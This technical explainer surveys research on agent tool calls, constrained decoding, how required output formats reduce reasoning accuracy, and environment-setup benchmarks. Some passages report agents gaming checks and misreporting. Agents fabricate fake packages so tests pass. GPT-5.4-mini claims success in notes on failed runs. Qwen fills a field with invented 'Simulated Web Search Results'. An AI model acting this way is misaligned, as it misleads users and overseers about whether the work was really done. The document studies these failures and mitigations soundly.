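Constrained decoding prevents malformed calls by restricting the model's choice of tokens. Let *p(x)* be the probability that the model gives to token *x* after the text so far, and let *a(x)* be 1 if the format allows that token next and 0 if it does not. The software then draws the token from a new distribution,

*q(x)* = *p(x)a(x)* / Σ *p(y)a(y)*,

where the sum runs over all tokens *y*. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give an equivalent formula. Forbidden tokens get a probability of zero, and the others keep their relative probabilities.

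Suppose the model has written `"last_row":` and assigns probabilities of 0.65 to a quotation mark (the start of `"five"`), 0.25 to 5 and 0.10 to 6. The schema requires a number, so the software excludes the quotation mark and divides the other two probabilities by 0.35. This raises the probability of 5 to about 0.71 and of 6 to about 0.29. The call is certain to contain a number, but it may be the wrong one. If the length limit cuts the reply short, the syntax can also be incomplete.

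Constrained decoding also checks only whether the next token is allowed, not whether it leads to a likely ending, as Lee and colleagues explain. Suppose a schema permits two sheet names, `March_2025` and `Orders`. The model starts with `March` with a probability of 0.9 and writes `Orders` with a probability of 0.1. After `March`, it would add `_2025` only 1% of the time. Constrained decoding allows `March` and then forces the rest, so it produces `March_2025` 90% of the time. Choosing between the complete names in proportion to their probabilities, 0.009 and 0.1, would instead produce `Orders` about 92% of the time. Exact comparison is impractical for long outputs, though approximate methods exist.

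A schema covers only the parts of a call that it describes. The schema for a file-writing tool usually requires only that the content be text, so an agent can save broken JSON through a valid call. Stricter tool calls might therefore not have prevented the malformed key that made Gemini 3 Flash fail the scheduling task in OpenCode. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to OpenCode's longer instructions, but its tools also differ from those in the minimal harness where the model succeeded, so length may not be the only cause.

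Catching wrong values requires another kind of check. Yeats and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect bad calls from a model's internal activity. Given one correct and one incorrect call, the classifier rated the incorrect one more suspicious over 80% of the time for most models, and it worked better on 70-billion-parameter models than on smaller ones. However, classifiers trained to spot wrong values in one set of tasks reached at most 70% to 75% accuracy on another. Flagging a call also doesn't show that the model had the right value available.

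### When a schema blocks tool calls

Developers often want an agent to look something up and then return its findings as JSON for another program, so they turn on tools and an output schema together. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) found in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* that this combination can stop the agent from using tools at all. After first noticing the problem in a company's working agent, they tested six open models (20 to 397 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on business research that required outside information, such as checking whether a company was legitimate.

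When given tools but no schema, every model called a tool in every session. When a schema was added, with the same prompts, tools and tasks, GPT-5.4-mini still did so, but the six open models never called one. They also made no calls with a schema of only one to three fields, or with a setting that was supposed to force a tool call.

Li and colleagues traced the missing tool calls to SGLang, a program for running language models. SGLang applied the JSON schema from the first token of the reply, so the reply had to begin with a brace. This blocked the tag in angle brackets that Qwen models use to begin a tool call. Training a model on as many as 6,000 further examples did not help, because SGLang blocks tokens after the model has computed their probabilities.

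The replies looked like failures of judgement or honesty. GPT-OSS-20B tended to return empty lists. Qwen3.5-122B filled one field with "Simulated Web Search Results" without searching. Some replies set a field called `need_search` to true, which suggests that the model recognized what the task required. Li and colleagues also propose that models may prioritize satisfying the schema over acting, but the blocked tokens are enough to explain Qwen's missing calls. The cause is less certain for models with other call formats.

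Their remedy is to run the model in two passes. In the first, the model can use its tools and has no output schema. The harness then adds the results to the prompt, turns the tools off and asks for the final answer under the schema. The share of sessions with a tool call rose from 0% to 100%, and all the final answers were valid JSON. The second pass takes extra time and tokens, since the model must reread the request and the tool results.

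The experiment was small, with five rounds per model in each condition. A session counted as successful if the agent called a tool and returned valid JSON, whether or not the answer was right. The experiment therefore shows that the two-pass method restores tool use, but it didn't measure the quality of the resulting research.

### Reading what a tool returns

A valid tool call is of little use if the model misreads the reply. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 1,298 questions about JSON from real web services, including hotel bookings, flight seats and company filings. The average reply was 24,000 to 74,000 characters long, depending on the service. The questions required finding a single value, listing all the entries that met a condition, or doing a calculation over several entries. The models either answered directly or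 wrote Python code to find the answer.

| Model | Direct answers correct (%) | Answers from code correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 52 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70 | 62 |

Twelve of the 15 models did better with code, but Granite, the smallest, did much worse. On questions that only required looking up a value, it was right 86% of the time when it answered directly and 43% when it wrote code.

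GPT-OSS-120B scored low on direct answers partly because the scoring required an almost exact match and models often added unwanted text. On about 500 questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B's answers averaged 1,044 characters, while the correct answers averaged six characters. In one case it gave the right number of rooms, 20, and then kept reasoning.

Other errors were real misreadings. Models took the right field from the wrong record, such as the area of a different hotel room, or confused `name`, `room_name` and `name_without_policy`. Accuracy also fell with longer replies, by 7% for GPT-4o and 91% for Mistral Large as the JSON grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens.

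When Kate and colleagues cut the JSON down to the relevant parts, accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points in the models they tested. They used the known solutions to decide what to keep, so this is an upper limit on what a harness could gain by trimming. Trimming this way also gives the model part of the solution, since finding the relevant record is part of the task. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may read such data better.

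### Tool calls in plain language or code

Developers can also avoid JSON tool calls. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) proposes a method in which the model thinks briefly about the request, lists every available tool and writes YES or NO beside each. Ordinary software then reads the list and runs the chosen tools. Across ten models and 6,400 trials in customer service and mental health support, the share of correct choices rose from 69% to 88%. Open models gained 26 percentage points and closed models gained 11.

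The new method also makes the model consider each tool separately before it replies to the user, so the gain does not come from the format alone. The tools took no parameters, so the model only had to answer YES to call one, whereas the workbook tool also needs arguments such as a file name or a row number.

Models can write a tool call's parameters in code. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, having them call tools either in JSON or from a short Python script. Eleven models did at least as well with Python. GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 72% with JSON to 83% with Python, though the much older GPT-4o scored 82% with JSON.

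The other three models did far worse with Python. GPT-4o fell to 55%, GPT-4.1 fell from 82% to 62%, and GPT-5.4-mini fell from 79% to 55%. They wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed actual line breaks, so any script longer than one line failed. Patel and colleagues attribute the problem to older models, but GPT-5.4-mini came out about seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, which didn't have it.

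A script can also make many calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop JSON calls when a task required about 70 at once, but it listed all 100 in a Python script. In the earlier calculation, an agent that put its 20 calls into one script would need one valid message instead of 20. If that message were valid 97% of the time, the agent would succeed on about 78% of tasks. In practice, a longer script has more places for an error, one syntax error can lose every call, and the model cannot read one result before choosing the next call.

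## How a required output format affects reasoning

A model can write valid JSON and still give a worse answer than it would have in plain prose, even though the format governs only how the answer looks. The *format tax* is this loss in accuracy, measured as the model's accuracy when it may answer freely minus its accuracy when it must use a given format. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in prose and 74 right in JSON, the tax is 6 points.

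A required output format often affects a language model's reasoning, because the model does much of that reasoning in the text it writes, where each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose a model has to report the average of four orders from March. It is more likely to give the correct answer, 90, if it has already written "120 + 80 + 100 + 60 = 360". If the schema begins with the field `average`, the model has to answer before it can write out the sum, whereas putting a `reasoning` field first lets it do the sum there.

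### The original finding and its critics

The dispute began when *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reason worse when they have to answer in JSON, XML or YAML. The table gives the paper's JSON results for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Last Letter, in which the model has to join the last letters of several words. The results are averaged over nine wordings of the prompt.

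| Correct answers (%) | GSM8K, prose | GSM8K, JSON | Last Letter, prose | Last Letter, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77 | 49 | 57 | 25 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87 | 23 | 58 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89 | 89 | 65 | 77 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75 | 49 | 70 | 28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 84 | 57 | 39 |

The losses had different causes. Claude 3 Haiku's score on GSM8K probably collapsed in large part because 60% of its JSON replies did not parse. Parsing failures explain little of Llama's loss on Last Letter, since they affected only 0.15% of its replies. In JSON mode, a setting that makes a model return JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every Last Letter reply and scored below 2%.

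JSON also helped on some classification tasks. When Gemini had to choose among 49 medical diagnoses, its score rose from 42% in prose to 60% with JSON instructions and 85% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format kept the model to the listed options.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the prompts for prose and JSON were not comparable. Kurt works for .txt, a company that sells software for structured output, but the criticism is easy to check. One of the JSON-mode prompts told the model that it must use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt also questioned the use of Claude 3 Haiku to extract final answers from the replies for scoring. On one set of recorded prose replies, measured accuracy was 35% with a strict text search, 57% with Claude and 61% with a more flexible search that Kurt wrote. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B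 scored slightly higher in enforced JSON on all three reasoning tests that Kurt reran.

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed that Kurt's supposedly unstructured prompts for GSM8K and Last Letter also asked for JSON. Kurt had therefore compared enforced JSON with unenforced JSON, which is a poor test of how much accuracy models lose when asked for JSON. Castillo rewrote the prompts so that the model could answer in plain text, and Llama still lost almost no accuracy with structured output. But GPT-4o-mini lost accuracy on Shuffled Objects, which tests whether a model can track who holds what after a series of swaps. Its score fell from 95% to 90% when the prompt contained no worked examples, and from 93% to 66% when it contained three. Poor prompts explain most of the original result for Llama, but they don't explain the loss of accuracy in every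 model.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt, enforce it with constrained decoding, or do both. Lee and colleagues measured separately how much each method reduces performance. They tested ten models in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, using competition maths (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and writing tasks. Each model answered first with no required format, then with a prompt that asked for the format, and then with the same prompt plus constrained decoding.

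The table averages results over the three reasoning tests and all available formats. The first six models are open, and Claude and Grok supported constrained decoding only for JSON.

| Model | Free-form accuracy (%) | Change when the prompt asks for a format | Change when the decoder also enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
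| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 |

Averaged over the open models, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and to 55.7% when the decoder enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Lee and colleagues tested 72 combinations of open model, reasoning test and format. Format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of them, and in 36 of those the effect appeared even without enforcement. Adding worked examples or a full description of the schema to the prompt did not remove the loss.

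Enforcement reduces accuracy more in some cases than it does on average. On maths, asking for JSON lowered the open models' scores by 6.6 points on average, and enforcing it raised the loss to about 11. SmolLM3-3B, the smallest, lost 12 points when asked for JSON and 23 when the decoder enforced it. GPT-5.4-nano had no trouble with enforced JSON, but enforced XML lowered its maths score by 59 points. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it mainly on JSON. Verma (2026) attributes the loss to enforcement rather than the request, in a chapter of *Inference for Reasoning Models* called "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". How much of the loss comes from each probably depends on the model and the schema.

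Model size alone does not predict how much accuracy a model loses when it must use a required format. Qwen3-32B lost almost as much as Qwen3-8B, and the much smaller SmolLM3-3B lost less than both. This is partly because SmolLM3-3B scored 23% on GPQA when answering in prose, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had no accuracy above chance to lose on that test. Three inexpensive closed models lost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. Their developers may have trained them for this, but outsiders can't tell.

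### Why valid output did not mean better answers

Constrained decoding raised the open models' share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve their accuracy, mainly because of how Lee and colleagues scored the replies. They wanted to measure reasoning, so they counted a correct answer even when it came in broken JSON. On the March orders, their scorer would accept `{"average": 90` despite the missing brace. Adding the brace would therefore not change the score for 90, or for a wrong answer such as 144.

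If validity and correctness were unrelated, a strict grader that accepted only replies that were both valid and correct would have recorded a rise from about 32% to 51%. Constrained decoding can therefore help an agent whose harness rejects broken JSON, even though it does not reverse the loss in reasoning caused by requesting the format.

The format tax is separate from the loss caused by malformed output. In the repair-only test, the helper may fix a bracket but not a number, so the helper could not recover any of this loss. If a model gets an answer wrong only when it responds in JSON, the error is a logical failure by that test. The error is still part of the elicitation gap, because the same model gets the answer right with a different prompt.

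### Answering first and formatting second

Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by splitting the work into two calls. The model first answers in prose, without being told about the required format, and is then given its answer and asked to convert it. This significantly improved accuracy over a single call in 42 of the 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. The average gain was 6.8 points, and token use roughly doubled.

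Extended thinking, in which the model writes hidden reasoning before its visible reply, had a similar effect in a single call. It significantly improved 43 comparisons but worsened 11. It did not help with writing. When Qwen3-8B had to write in LaTeX, its quality score, as judged by another model, fell 14 points from 51.5. Using two calls reduced that loss to 6 points.

Both methods let the model reason before it formats its answer. Without them, 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free-form ones, typically by about 160 tokens. Answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length changed most. About 24% of correct free-form answers became wrong when the prompt asked for a format. That figure overstates the harm, because Lee and colleagues sampled only one reply per question, and some answers would have changed on a second free-form try. Since overall accuracy fell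 by only about 4 points, many other answers must have changed from wrong to right.

Part of the gain from two calls may also come from something other than recovered reasoning. On GPQA, four of the six open models ended up 4 to 8 points above their free-form scores, which a change of format alone could not achieve. The request to convert the answer repeats the question, so the model may reconsider the question or clearly state an answer that the scorer had missed.

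### Long schemas and token limits

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found much larger losses, including one in Claude Haiku 4.5, which had lost nothing in Lee and colleagues' tests. Fan used MATH-Hard, 100 competition problems from the hardest level of the dataset that MATH-500 also comes from. A short prompt asked the model to think step by step and give a number. The JSON prompt was more than 20 times as long and required about 25 kinds of entry, including an estimate of the problem's difficulty, the unit of every known value and another way to check the answer.

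A prompt like that changes the task as well as the format, so Fan wrote a control prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose under plain headings.

| Correct answers (%) | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The longer instructions alone lowered Haiku's score by 8 points and GPT-4o-mini's by about 9. Requiring JSON output lowered their scores by a further 28 and 19 points, while Sonnet's score fell by almost nothing.

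Most of Haiku's loss came from a 2,048-token limit on its replies. The limit cut off 49% of its JSON replies, and nearly all of those were wrong. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens and kept the prompt the same, Haiku's score rose from 52.5% to 84.0%. That is higher than its score in the prose control, which Fan did not repeat with the higher limit. For Haiku, then, the control is weak evidence that JSON itself does much harm. Verma shows that a limit alone can greatly distort a score. Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on GSM8K with an eight-token limit and 93.18% with a 1,024-token limit.

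GPT-4o-mini provides better evidence that the format itself lowers performance. None of its replies reached the limit, and raising the limit increased its score only from 34% to 36%.

The result for Sonnet is less certain than it looks in the table. In a related batch of tests, Sonnet scored 93% with the detailed JSON prompt, but when Fan repeated the test later, it scored 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service. But Sonnet's scores with shorter schemas and in prose stayed stable, so the claim that it can handle a long schema without losing accuracy needs another test.

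The simplest schema that left room for reasoning had only a reasoning field and an answer field, and it did little harm. Haiku scored 90%, GPT-4o 59% and GPT-4o-mini 58%, all close to or above their free-form scores. A slightly longer schema, which asked for an approach and a list of calculation steps, cut GPT-4o-mini's score from 59% to 47%, though Haiku and GPT-4o lost little or nothing. When the schema had room only for the answer, GPT-4o's score fell from 56% to 17%.

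Forced function calling, which requires a model to reply with a tool call, had an even larger effect. GPT-4o-mini filled in the arguments without writing any reasoning and solved 10% of the problems, compared with 60% in prose. When the call was optional, it made one on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. An agent's harness can avoid the problem by letting the model write text before each call, and Haiku scored 88% that way.

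Fan also tried delayed formatting, in which the model solves the problem in prose and then converts the solution to JSON within the same reply. Haiku's score rose from 54% to 82%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 37% to 57%. Fan counts this as recovering 80% and 87% of the loss. But the delayed prompt also used a much shorter schema, and both models had done at least as well with the two-field schema without the delay. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of reasoning first from that of filling in fewer fields.

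### Why the results for Haiku differ

Lee and colleagues found that asking for JSON raised Haiku 4.5's maths score by about 1 point, while Fan found that it lowered the score by 36 points. The tests differed in several ways.

| | MATH-500 | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500, mixed difficulty | 100, hardest level |
| Haiku's free-form score | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| Fields in the schema | 2 | About 25 |
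| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Change with JSON (points) | +1.1 | −36.2 |

Difficulty explains little of the difference. Haiku did almost as well in prose on the harder problems, and the two-field schema did not lower its score on them. The token limit explains most of the difference, since raising it recovered 31.5 of the 36.2 points. A long schema hurts mainly because it uses up the tokens. The remaining 4.7 points are fewer than Haiku lost to detailed instructions in prose, so JSON may not have caused them.

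The two results are therefore compatible. Haiku can reason well in JSON if the schema is short and the output limit is high. A developer who sees a small model fail with a long schema should check how many replies were cut off before concluding anything about its reasoning.

### When format has no effect or helps

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found no causal effect of format on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. They had it answer eight sets of questions in prose, JSON, XML and YAML, varied the role that the prompt assigned to it (a maths teacher or a detective, for example), and tested whether the scores differed by more than chance. The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of question set and format, each judged at two levels of statistical significance. The five scenarios that showed an effect come from three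 of these combinations. One was a gain, with YAML raising GPT-4o's score on Last Letter from 94% to 98%.

This null result is consistent with the other experiments. The schema had only a reasoning field and an answer field, and GPT-4o already scored above 90% in prose on three of the eight sets. Some tests were also too small to detect a moderate effect. On one set of 40 questions, a change from 25% to 33% was not significant. A newer model, GPT-4.1, fell from 98.5% to 86% on Shuffled Objects in JSON, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 lost no accuracy in any format.

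Smaller models were more sensitive to the required format. Yuan and colleagues tested four of them on GSM8K in three formats, and scores fell in ten of the twelve cases, though only two of the drops were clearly larger than chance would explain. They scored the replies twice, once on only the questions the model answered in valid form and once counting every invalid reply as wrong, so that comparing the scores separates reasoning errors from formatting errors.

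| Correct answers (%) | Valid output only, prose | Valid output only, JSON | All questions, prose | All questions, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 60 | 84 | 59 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 92 | 89 | 88 | 71 |

Llama lost 24 points even when its JSON was valid, so better syntax would barely have helped it. Most of Phi's loss came from invalid JSON, since it lost 17 points overall but only 3 on valid output. Constrained decoding might recover much of Phi's loss, but Llama needs a different prompt or a separate formatting step.

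A format can also improve reasoning by making a model write more of it. When answering in prose, Olmo 3.1 32B guessed on 16% of the logic puzzles without reasoning, and Lee and colleagues found that a required reasoning field prevented this. Nemotron 3 Nano tended to start those puzzles by filling in a table before working through the clues. In JSON, it worked through them in order and scored about 8 points higher. The effect also depends on the subject. In Fan's tests, JSON lowered Haiku's physics score by 13 points but raised its law score by 15, and going through the options one by one seems to help with law questions.

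### Displaced reasoning or shared capacity

These results have two possible explanations. In the *displacement* explanation, the model's ability is intact, but the format shortens its written reasoning, cuts it off or puts it after the answer. In the *shared-capacity* explanation, which Fan favours, keeping track of brackets, field names and types uses some of the limited capacity the model needs for reasoning. A required format would then be an auxiliary demand that makes the model reason worse even when it has plenty of room to write.

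The readings make different predictions for weaker models. If displacement is right, a required format lowers a weaker model's score more when the model needs more written steps to reach an answer. Haiku fits this description, typically using 665 tokens on problems that both models solved, compared with 94 for Sonnet. Under the same reading, enough tokens and a reasoning field at the start should restore the model's whole free-form score, however elaborate the rest of the schema is.

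If formatting and reasoning share the model's capacity, extra room to reason will not be enough to remove the loss in accuracy. The loss should grow with the complexity of the schema and be largest on tasks near the limit of the model's ability, which a weaker model reaches on easier tasks. Very easy tasks would leave capacity to spare, and impossible ones would leave no accuracy to lose. Both explanations predict that answering first and formatting second will help, so an improvement from doing this would not show which is correct.

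Displacement explains Haiku's recovery under a higher token limit and the collapse of models that had no space to reason. It explains GPT-4o-mini's results less well. GPT-4o-mini wrote more tokens under the long schema than in free prose (852 against 752) and never reached the limit, yet it scored 19 points lower than with the same headings in prose. Fan also found that, across four models and four harder test sets, JSON reduced performance more for models with lower scores on the other tests (p = 0.004). But with only four models, capacity is hard to separate from age and developer, since the two lowest scorers were both older OpenAI models.

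Other results suggest that limited capacity is not the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 8B lost 24 points in JSON but none in XML, although both schemas had the same two fields. A general shortage of capacity should have hurt it in both. GPT-5.4-nano showed the opposite pattern, doing worse with enforced XML than with enforced JSON. Models may have learned habits tied to particular formats, such as giving short answers in JSON. That would be a form of displacement, and further training could change it.

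If a weaker model's reply was cut off, raising the token limit is an easy fix, but a model that fails within the limit may need a shorter schema or a second call. In either case, the free-form score shows how well the model could do without the required format. GPT-4o-mini solves only about 60% of Fan's problems in prose, so even if it did as well with the format, it would still fail about 40 of the 100.

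## Environment setup: packages, paths and versions

An agent can write a correct tool call and still get nothing useful back because the program it calls is missing, outdated or in another folder. *Environment setup* means installing the packages and programs a task needs, in the right versions, and setting the correct paths. This may take one command for the March orders, but a person can spend several hours getting someone else's research software to run.

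### From a fresh machine to a working one

Suppose an agent's script uses pandas, a package for working with tables, to read an `.xlsx` file on a machine that has Python but no extra packages. The agent first has to find out what to install. The line `import pandas` shows that the script needs pandas, but pandas also needs the openpyxl package to read `.xlsx` files and does not install it by default. The agent may learn this only when the script fails to open the file.

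A package's import name can also differ from the name used to install it. Pan, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction*, give the example of code that imports `docx`, which comes from the package `python-docx`, although a different package is named `docx`. Repo2Run, an agent designed for setup work, installed `docx` by mistake in a real project after losing track of what the project's own files listed.

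The agent then installs what it has found, usually with a package manager such as pip, which downloads packages from a public index. Setup can fail at several points, and the agent sees each problem only after fixing the one before it. Some packages contain code that the machine must compile first, so the installation may fail for lack of a compiler. Once the agent adds one, it may find that a system library is missing too. The program may then start but stop because it needs a running database.

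If package versions conflict, the agent has to find compatible releases or change the code to avoid one of the packages. A machine can also have several copies of Python, each with its own packages, so the agent must run its script with the right copy.

Finally, the agent has to check that the environment works. Opening the actual workbook is a much better test than an installation command that ends without an error, which is weak evidence.

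An early setup mistake can use up an agent's whole run. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by the agent Repo2Run to set up fhempy, a smart-home program. The install command failed because of a version conflict. The agent repeated similar commands, then switched to another installer, which fetched different versions and caused more errors. Failed installations can leave a machine in a worse state, and simple undo commands may not restore it. If the agent runs out of steps at this point, it scores zero without having started the actual task.

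### What one missing library costs

Chen and colleagues, who built SkVM, tested the effect of a missing package by removing a required library in two tasks. The success rates of two Qwen models fell to between 33% and 67%, and the models wrote two to four times as many tokens while trying workarounds that failed. Claude Opus 4.6 still succeeded in every run but wrote 56% to 69% more tokens, because it had to work out what was missing and install it.

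Their remedy, *environment binding*, does this work before the model starts. When a user installs a skill, SkVM lists the libraries, programs and system services that the skill relies on and quickly checks for each one. If one is missing, SkVM examines the machine more closely to find a way to supply it. It then writes a script that checks and repairs the dependencies each time, before the agent loads the skill. If the script fails, the model receives the script's output and has to solve the problem itself.

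Chen and colleagues tested three models with everything installed, with dependencies missing, and with the script in place. With the script, all three matched the scores, token use and speed they had with everything installed. The failures it prevented were therefore non-logical by the repair-only test.

This experiment covers only two tasks, and the reported percentages are consistent with as few as three runs of each. It shows that a missing library can make a weaker model fail a task it could otherwise do, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens in ordinary use.

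### Tests in which setup is the whole task

*EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) tested setup on far more projects, with 329 Python repositories (folders holding a project's code) and 665 in Java or Kotlin. For each, a model had to write a script that set up the project. The Python check looked for imported packages that were not installed, and the Java and Kotlin check tried to compile the code.

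Eliseeva and colleagues first tried scripts that read a project's configuration files and ran the standard installation commands. These worked for 15.9% of the Python candidate projects and 31.6% of the others, and they left those projects out to keep the benchmark hard. They then tested two OpenAI models, which either wrote an installation script in one go or worked as agents that could run commands and read the results.

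| Repositories set up (%) | Python, one go | Python, agent | Java and Kotlin, one go | Java and Kotlin, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.6 | 5.5 | 11.1 | 26.8 |

On the Java and Kotlin projects, seeing the error messages helped far more than using the larger model. On a sample of 30 Python projects, scripts written by experts succeeded 66.7% of the time, so most of these projects could be set up, but the best automated method succeeded 10% of the time.

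Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025), in *PIPer*, examined 40 of GPT-4o's Python scripts, only two of which had worked. In ten cases the project used packages that its configuration files did not list, and in nine the script left out an optional group of packages, such as those for testing. Only four scripts had syntax errors, and three had unresolved version conflicts. GPT-4o's main difficulty was therefore finding out what to install, and better formatting would have helped little.

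Newer models differ much more from one another. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same harness and 51 setup tasks based on published research software. Each task began on a fresh Linux machine without graphics drivers or any of the project's software. The model had to get an experiment from the software's paper running, and a hidden program then ran a short version of that experiment and checked the output.

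| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Failed runs | Failed runs that the agent ended itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0 | 25 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1 | 27 | 5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.5 | 37 | 15 |
| Grok-4.20 | 11.8 | 45 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.8 | 47 | 42 |

Of the 181 failures, 82 involved a crash, a missing dependency or a compilation error that a general check could detect. The other 99 passed that check but did not produce what the experiment required. In 102 failures, the agent chose to stop before running out of time or steps. GPT-5.4-mini did this in nearly all its failed runs, and in 17 of them it reported success in its notes.

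Stronger models also misjudged when they had finished. GPT-5.3-Codex had to set up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. It declared success after the project's library worked on a toy example, but the real experiment needed another package that it had never installed.

After a failed command, agents read the logs or changed the command 53% of the time in successful runs and 36% of the time in failed ones. They waited or tried the same thing again more often in failed runs. Some of this difference may be because harder projects produce errors that are harder to interpret.

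### How much the harness matters

A model's setup score also depends on its harness. Zhou and colleagues tested eight systems, all running Qwen3.5-plus, on 100 of EnvBench's Python projects. Their system, SetupX, can return the machine to an earlier state and look up fixes that worked on other projects. It set up 92% of the projects, or 82% without the stored fixes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, set up 73% with the same Qwen model.

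When Zhou and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-plus with Claude Opus 4.6, SetupX's score stayed at 92% and the cost rose more than tenfold. This suggests that a cheaper model can do as well as a stronger one when it has a good collection of past fixes. But they don't report testing Opus without the collection, where its own ability to diagnose errors would have mattered most.

Pan and colleagues later compared SetupX with other systems on 200 Python projects, favouring projects an agent had failed to set up within ten steps. All the agents ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a low-cost model. The table shows how often the finished environment could load the project's tests, and the average share of those tests that passed.

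| System | Environments that loaded the tests (%) | Tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| pipreqs (a plain script, no model) | 10.0 | 11.6 |
| Repo2Run | 42.5 | 34.7 |
| RAT | 44.0 | 40.4 |
| SWE-agent | 50.0 | 35.6 |
| SetupX | 52.5 | 45.9 |
| Claude Code | 71.5 | 50.3 |
| Graph2Env | 81.0 | 59.3 |

In this test, SetupX did much worse than Claude Code, the reverse of Zhou and colleagues' result. The reason is unclear because the two tests used different projects, models and scoring, but SetupX's advantage evidently does not carry over to every test. Even when using the same model, the best and worst agents scored 38.5 points apart.

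Graph2Env, Pan and colleagues' own system, keeps a list of everything the project needs, with each item's dependencies and whether it is in place. SWE-agent's score rose from 50% to 62% when its prompt included the first version of this list and an installation script based on it. Graph2Env also rebuilds the finished environment from scratch before accepting it, whereas Claude Code checked its environments only on the machine it had been modifying. When the researchers recreated the environments, only one of Graph2Env's failed to build, compared with 22 of Claude Code's.

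### Fake packages and weak checks

A setup score is only as reliable as the check used to produce it. When Zhou and colleagues examined EnvBench's method, 90% of the projects passed the method's check for missing imports, but only 38% passed when an agent tried to import the packages.

Agents can also pass a check by faking packages they cannot install. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) built four small projects that each needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to get, for example because it was on a private server. In almost every initial run, the agent wrote a fake replacement to make the tests pass. Repo2Run and SetupX mostly recorded these runs as successes. For the March orders, a fake openpyxl that returned invented rows would let the script finish and save a meaningless average.

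Telling the agent not to fake packages helped only partly. With SetupX and Qwen3.5-plus, the agent faked a package in all 16 runs without such a rule and in 15 of 24 runs with the rule in the prompt. Matter then built a simpler harness that combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem. Neither Qwen3.5-plus nor GPT-5.6 Luna faked a package in any of the 16 runs with this harness. The earlier behaviour therefore depended partly on the earlier harness, which had pushed the agent towards passing tests.

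### Training a small model for setup

Kovrigin and colleagues tested whether a small model could learn to write environment setup scripts. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 2,500 scripts that the larger Qwen3-32B had written and that ran without crashing. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores. GPT-4.1 read each script and scored it by predicting whether it would crash and how many imports would remain unresolved.

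| Result | Qwen3-8B | After training (PIPer) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvBench projects set up per run, of 329 | 2.6 | 19 | 19 |
| EnvBench scripts that failed to run, of 329 | 294 | 183 | 194 |
| Repo2Run projects set up in at least one of five tries, of 420 | 32 | 103 | 67 |
| Terminal-Bench tasks solved in at least one of ten tries, of 80 | 8 | 4 | 25 |

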